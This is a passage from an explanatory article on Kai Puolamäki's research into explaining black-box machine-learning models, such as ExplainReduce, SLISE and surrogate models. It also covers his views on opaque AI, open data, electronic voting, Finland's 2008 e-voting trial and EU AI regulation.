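of the best possible. For five models the guarantee is 67 per cent. It concerns only the choice among the available models, so if all of them are poor, the best five will be poor too.

In practice the greedy algorithm did much better than this. Given 100 LIME models on each of four datasets, the five it chose reached 97 to 99 per cent of the coverage of the best possible five, found by brute force. Those five still left 14 to 22 per cent of the items without an adequate model.

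ExplainReduce can also minimise the average loss, or balance loss and coverage, and the authors recommend the balanced version. Their main experiments used twelve datasets, from 2,059 used cars to 266,421 simulated particle jets, with black boxes that included neural networks and random forests. On most of the datasets, five selected models predicted the black box's output for new items at least about as well as the full set of 500 local models, and adding more models helped little. All versions did better than a random selection. A small set may predict better because a new item has no local model of its own, so it uses the model of the most similar known item. In the full set, that model may fit little beyond the item it was made for.

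ExplainReduce also compared well with other ways of summarising explanations. On census data about the incomes of 48,842 people, it matched or beat a selection method built into LIME, a method for merging decision rules called GLocalX, and an exact optimisation method. It took seconds, while GLocalX and the exact method took hundreds or thousands of seconds. GLocalX did slightly better on one other dataset, of telescope signals. However, a single linear model predicted the network's output for new people in the census data better than the reduced set of five local models, and better even than the full sets of 500, though it was accurate enough for only about 60 per cent of those people.

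### Objections to explaining a model afterwards

The group has found that equally accurate local models for the same item can depend on different attributes. In the random data, for example, if an item's first two attributes are both 1.2 and its third is 0, "output the first attribute" and "output the second attribute" are both exactly right. Björklund and colleagues found the same with housing data from Boston, where some items fitted only the models near them on the map and others fitted models in several places. ExplainReduce makes use of this redundancy, which allows one model to explain many items. It is still a problem for the refused applicant, because one equation might imply that she should earn more and another that she should pay on time, and the bank could give her whichever suited it. Seppäläinen and colleagues suggest using all the adequate models for an item as a measure of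 uncertainty, which would at least show her that the explanation is not settled, but they leave this to future work.

An imitation can also be faithful without showing how the model computes its output. One program might find the largest of three numbers by sorting them, and another by comparing them in pairs. Their outputs are always identical, so any method that uses only inputs and outputs must give them the same explanation. The group's methods work this way and do not study the internal parts of a neural network. The SLISE paper is a partial exception. It uses the activity of one internal layer as the input and explains how the later layers turn it into a digit, but it still treats those later layers as a black box.

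Using real data also has a drawback here. In the example of the two bands, SLISE cannot distinguish the two models because they differ only in the gap between the bands. That is reasonable as long as no real item ever falls there. But a bank that wants to know how its network would treat a very unusual or fraudulent applicant needs to test the network on such cases, and it may have only artificial data for this.

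Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, opposes relying on explanations of black-box models for high-stakes decisions. In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, she argued that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, since a perfect one would make the black box unnecessary. She proposed instead training a model that people can read from the start. For data with meaningful attributes, she also disputed the common belief that such models are less accurate. In one of her examples, a few rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use.

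Her argument applies well to the bank, whose data are a table of incomes and late payments. If a short equation predicts repayment as well as the network does, the bank should use it to decide and show it to the applicant, rather than give the applicant an approximation of the network. The argument is weaker for the vapour pressures, because the chemists' black box is a physical calculation that they want to understand and trust more than any short formula.

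Some of the group's recent work moves toward the interpretable models Rudin advocates. In *Fast and Interpretable Machine Learning Modelling of Atmospheric Molecular Clusters*, Seppäläinen, Kubečka and colleagues (2025) predict the binding energy of small clusters of molecules, the first stage in the formation of new airborne particles. Their model finds the k most similar clusters with known energies and averages those energies, so a chemist can look at the structures behind any prediction. It was slightly less accurate than kernel ridge regression, a more complex method that chemists often use, but orders of magnitude faster. It also handled datasets of more than 250,000 entries, and its error on clusters larger than any in the training data was often close to one kilocalorie per mole. Its predictions are only partly interpretable, however, because the similarity measure that selects the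 clusters is itself a complicated function of many numbers.

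## What he has said about opaque models, openness and regulation

Puolamäki has also argued for understandable models outside his research papers. His fullest public statement is a chapter on AI in scientific research in *Tekoälyratkaisut tänään ja tulevaisuudessa* ("AI solutions today and in the future"; Ailisto, Myllymäki and colleagues, 2022). The Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future commissioned the book for politicians and citizens. In a University of Helsinki interview from the 2018–2019 term, he discusses some of the same topics and also gives his views on electronic voting.

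### Opaque models

In the 2022 chapter, Puolamäki wrote that machine learning is useful, and often opaque, because the computer works out its own rules from examples. To tell soil types apart in satellite images, for instance, it learns from example images instead of following programmed rules, and the rules it works out may be very complicated. Many AI methods, though not all, therefore produce black boxes, which he called one of AI's biggest challenges.

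To explain why, he asked how scientific knowledge can grow if nobody can understand how a model works, and how anyone can trust the model, especially in new conditions, if its principles are obscure. He added that automated decisions raise exactly the same problem. When a computer system decides on a loan, for example, it is important to know the grounds for the decision.

An opaque model can add to knowledge indirectly, but it leaves the mechanism unexplained, which is often what scientists want to know. For example, biologists plan experiments using protein shapes predicted by AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's neural network, although nobody can tell from the network why a protein folds as it does.

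The second question is harder to answer. Suppose a model predicts particle levels in Helsinki's air from the temperature, which works because people there burn more wood when it is cold. Testing the model on more data from Helsinki would not reveal a problem. A researcher who can see that the model relies on temperature would know not to use it in a city where most of the particles are desert dust. There are also protections that don't require understanding the model. The dblp bibliography lists a 2021 paper by Oikarinen, Henri Tiittanen, Henelius and Puolamäki on detecting when a model's input data have changed, without knowing the correct answers. Detecting a change can show the researcher that she should distrust the model in the new city, but she would still have to find out why.

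In the earlier interview, Puolamäki said that people should be able to understand "the inner workings of machines" and have a say in decisions. This was more than he asked for in 2022, which was the grounds for a decision. His group's surrogate models, which imitate only a model's outputs, do not explain its inner workings but come closer to providing those grounds.

### People and machines together

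Puolamäki wrote in 2022 that the real breakthrough would come from combining AI's ability to handle large datasets with people's broad expertise and values. He expected the two together to achieve much more than either could alone. In the interview, he had described his data-exploration tools as a way to combine the best of humans and machines.

Later evidence is less encouraging. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. Working together tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better, so a human partner may add less as AI improves at a task. But these experiments measured performance on tasks the researchers had set, and Puolamäki was also thinking of people's values, which affect what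 the task should be. He knew that people have limits too, and in 2019 he co-wrote an experimental study of cognitive limitations in judgements based on data, with Virpi Kalakoski as first author.

### Three stages of AI in a science, and the risk of missing out

The chapter divides the use of AI in a science roughly into three stages:

1. Researchers apply existing methods with little or no change, for example to group data or to recognise features in satellite images.
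2. AI researchers and specialists in the field develop new methods together, often over many years, and use them to study things that nobody could study before.
3. AI becomes an inseparable part of the field, as mathematics and statistics already are in the natural sciences, and the line between AI and "other" science blurs.

Puolamäki thought that some fields were only beginning the first stage and others, such as bioinformatics, were close to the third. Biologists once studied genes one at a time, he wrote with some exaggeration, and can now study the interactions of all an organism's genes at once. He expected many fields to move towards "virtual laboratories" like VILMA, where researchers study computer models of nature as well as nature itself. Researchers in a virtual laboratory need AI tools to understand its models, just as those in a real one need microscopes.

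Puolamäki saw AI in science mainly as an opportunity, and wrote that the greatest risk was that Finland, despite its strong research, would fail to use it. To prevent this, he wanted science degrees to include basic training in AI, and he wanted more top experts who understand both AI and another field. He argued that research funding would also benefit companies and public bodies, because many graduates go on to work there.

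He limited this judgement to the subject of his chapter and did not rank all the dangers of AI. Other contributors to the book were more worried. In the foreword, the committee warned of automated disinformation and of carelessly designed systems whose users do not understand them. Ailisto and Myllymäki wrote in the introduction that an AI that resembled human intelligence and could threaten people was very unlikely to arise by accident. Puolamäki's chapter does not discuss this question.

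The book also came out before ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. A limited search of Finnish media found no public statement by Puolamäki on AI risk or regulation since 2023. None of his titles on dblp up to October 2025 concerns language models or catastrophic risk, so there is no basis for attributing a view on either to him.

### Openness and electronic voting

Puolamäki was interested in openness before he began working on explanation. While he sat on the board of Electronic Frontier Finland, he advised ministries and parliament. His publication list at Aalto includes seven expert statements from 2002 to 2004, on free speech in the mass media, criminal material on the internet, privacy in electronic communications, copyright and spam. In the interview, he said that the association had wanted politicians to base decisions on facts and to value both open information and privacy.

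In 2022, Puolamäki argued that data produced with public money should be public by default and free for any service to use, unless there is a specific reason against it, such as privacy. Machine-learning methods generally learn from data, so a shortage of accessible data holds them back. He also wanted open-source AI software, which he compared to a road network that makes travel and trade easy. He had himself released a program for ordering fossil sites under an open-source licence in 2006.

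In the interview, Puolamäki argued against purely electronic voting because it forces everyone to rely on a complex computer system. Paper ballots can be counted in many places while representatives of different parties watch, so large-scale tampering is extremely hard to hide. His list has no statement on voting from his years on the board. The association, Electronic Frontier Finland, set out its own case in *Lausunto* (2006), a statement signed by Antti Honkela, who worked in the same university laboratory as Puolamäki. Honkela argued that voters must be able to check that the system has counted their votes correctly, but must not be able to prove to anyone else how they voted. He proposed a paper record for each voter to check, and warned that without one nobody could recover a voter's intention after an error.

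Such an error occurred in Finland's only trial, in the municipal elections of October 2008. Finland described it in an official report, the Council of Europe's *Contribution by Finland* (2010). Voters in three small municipalities could choose between paper and a touch screen at the polling station, and 12,234 of them voted on the screen. Another 232 started to, but the system did not record their votes. They had apparently removed their voting cards before pressing "OK", and no error message appeared. The fault was discovered because one voter went back to the polling station to check. There was no paper record, so officials could not recount the votes or find out how the 232 had meant to vote.

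In April 2009, the Supreme Administrative Court annulled three local elections and ordered new ones. According to the appellants' lawyers, in Turre's *E-voting appeal won*, the court also took into account problems with the voting cards sent to people's homes. The Cabinet decided to stop developing the system in January 2010, although the interview gives the impression that the court ended electronic voting in Finland. According to Postimees' *Finnish expert*, the government set a goal in 2016 of preparing for online voting in all elections, but dropped it after a working group reported. The group's chair, Johanna Suurpää, told Computer Weekly that the risks outweighed the benefits.

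The trial supports Puolamäki's point about having to trust a complex system, though it does not show that anyone tampered with the votes, which was the danger he stressed. The ministry had commissioned an audit from the University of Turku, but Electronic Frontier Finland refused to observe it because the suppliers required a non-disclosure agreement. The ministry also withheld some technical documents, partly as trade secrets, and the court upheld its refusal. Finland's report concluded that it was unsatisfactory that citizens could not get the information they needed to check the system. When officials opened the electronic ballot box, they projected every command onto a screen for those present, but only a computer expert could follow what was happening.

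### Rules for AI or for all information systems

In the 2022 chapter, Puolamäki warned lawmakers not to write rules specifically for AI without a good reason. Many of the dangers, including discrimination and the loss of privacy, are older than AI, and it can be hard to separate a system's AI components from the rest. He argued that if a rule is necessary, it should apply to information systems in general. He feared that regulation could, at worst, block new technologies, and he asked lawmakers to make sure that it did not needlessly hinder research. This fits his three stages, because a law specific to AI becomes harder to apply as AI becomes harder to distinguish from everything else.

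The committee took a similar view in the book's foreword. It called AI difficult or even impossible to define, and compared the problem to Finland's experience with genetic engineering, where officials had tried to apply definitions from the early 1990s to gene editing, which was invented later. The committee had asked the contributors for permission to use their texts as expert opinions on EU policy, but it drew on many of them, so its caution cannot be credited to Puolamäki alone. *Lausunto* (Koulu and Koivisto, 2020), a statement by two legal scholars, supports his point about history. It notes that Finnish authorities had introduced computer systems gradually over decades, largely without debate on legal policy.

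The European Union chose rules specifically for AI. In its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, the European Commission (2020) argued that opacity, complexity and partly autonomous behaviour can make it hard to check whether an AI system complies with existing law. The EU AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" uses, such as judging whether a person is creditworthy. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. The Act exempts systems made solely for scientific research, which addresses much of Puolamäki's concern about research.

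Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment also added a ban, applying from 2 December 2026, on apps that make fake nude images of people. In Finland, Puolamäki's former association, Electronic Frontier Finland, objected in its *Lausunto* (2024) that the draft law for carrying out the Act gave authorities many powers but hardly any duties, and exempted public bodies too broadly from fines.

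### Does opacity justify rules for AI?

Puolamäki's worry about opacity seems to count against his position on regulation. He says black boxes arise because machine-learning methods make their own rules, while a programmer writes the rules of an ordinary program and can usually read them. That looks like a good reason to regulate AI differently from ordinary programs. He did not discuss this tension in the chapter, so the arguments on both sides here are analysis, not his stated views.

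One reply is that a duty to explain can apply to the decision, whatever technology produced it. A refused loan applicant needs reasons whether her score came from a neural network or a points table written by a bank employee. EU data protection law already works this way for fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an explanation of how her data had been used. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. A good local surrogate model can provide that information. *Lausunto* (2022), a statement from Finland's Office of the Chancellor of Justice (Oikeuskanslerinvirasto), shows that Finland was also drafting rules for automated decisions in public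 administration that year.

The voting trial also supports the general approach. Voters could not check the system because its code was secret and it kept no paper record. Neither problem involved machine learning, so a law on opaque AI would not have covered it.

A duty to explain single decisions does less to address Puolamäki's other concern, whether a model works in new conditions. Suppose the bank trained its network on loans to people over 40 and now uses it on students. Every refused student could receive an accurate account of how the network reached its score, and the scores could still be worthless. Checking the training data would reveal the problem, but that check makes sense only for systems that learn from data. Lawmakers could instead require that every system used for important decisions, including the hand-written table, be tested on the kinds of people it will be used on.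 That would keep the rule general, but they would have to decide which decisions are important enough to justify the cost. The AI Act already makes a similar distinction between high-risk uses and others, though only for AI. Puolamäki's position is therefore most convincing for rules based on how a decision can affect people, and least convincing for checks on training data.
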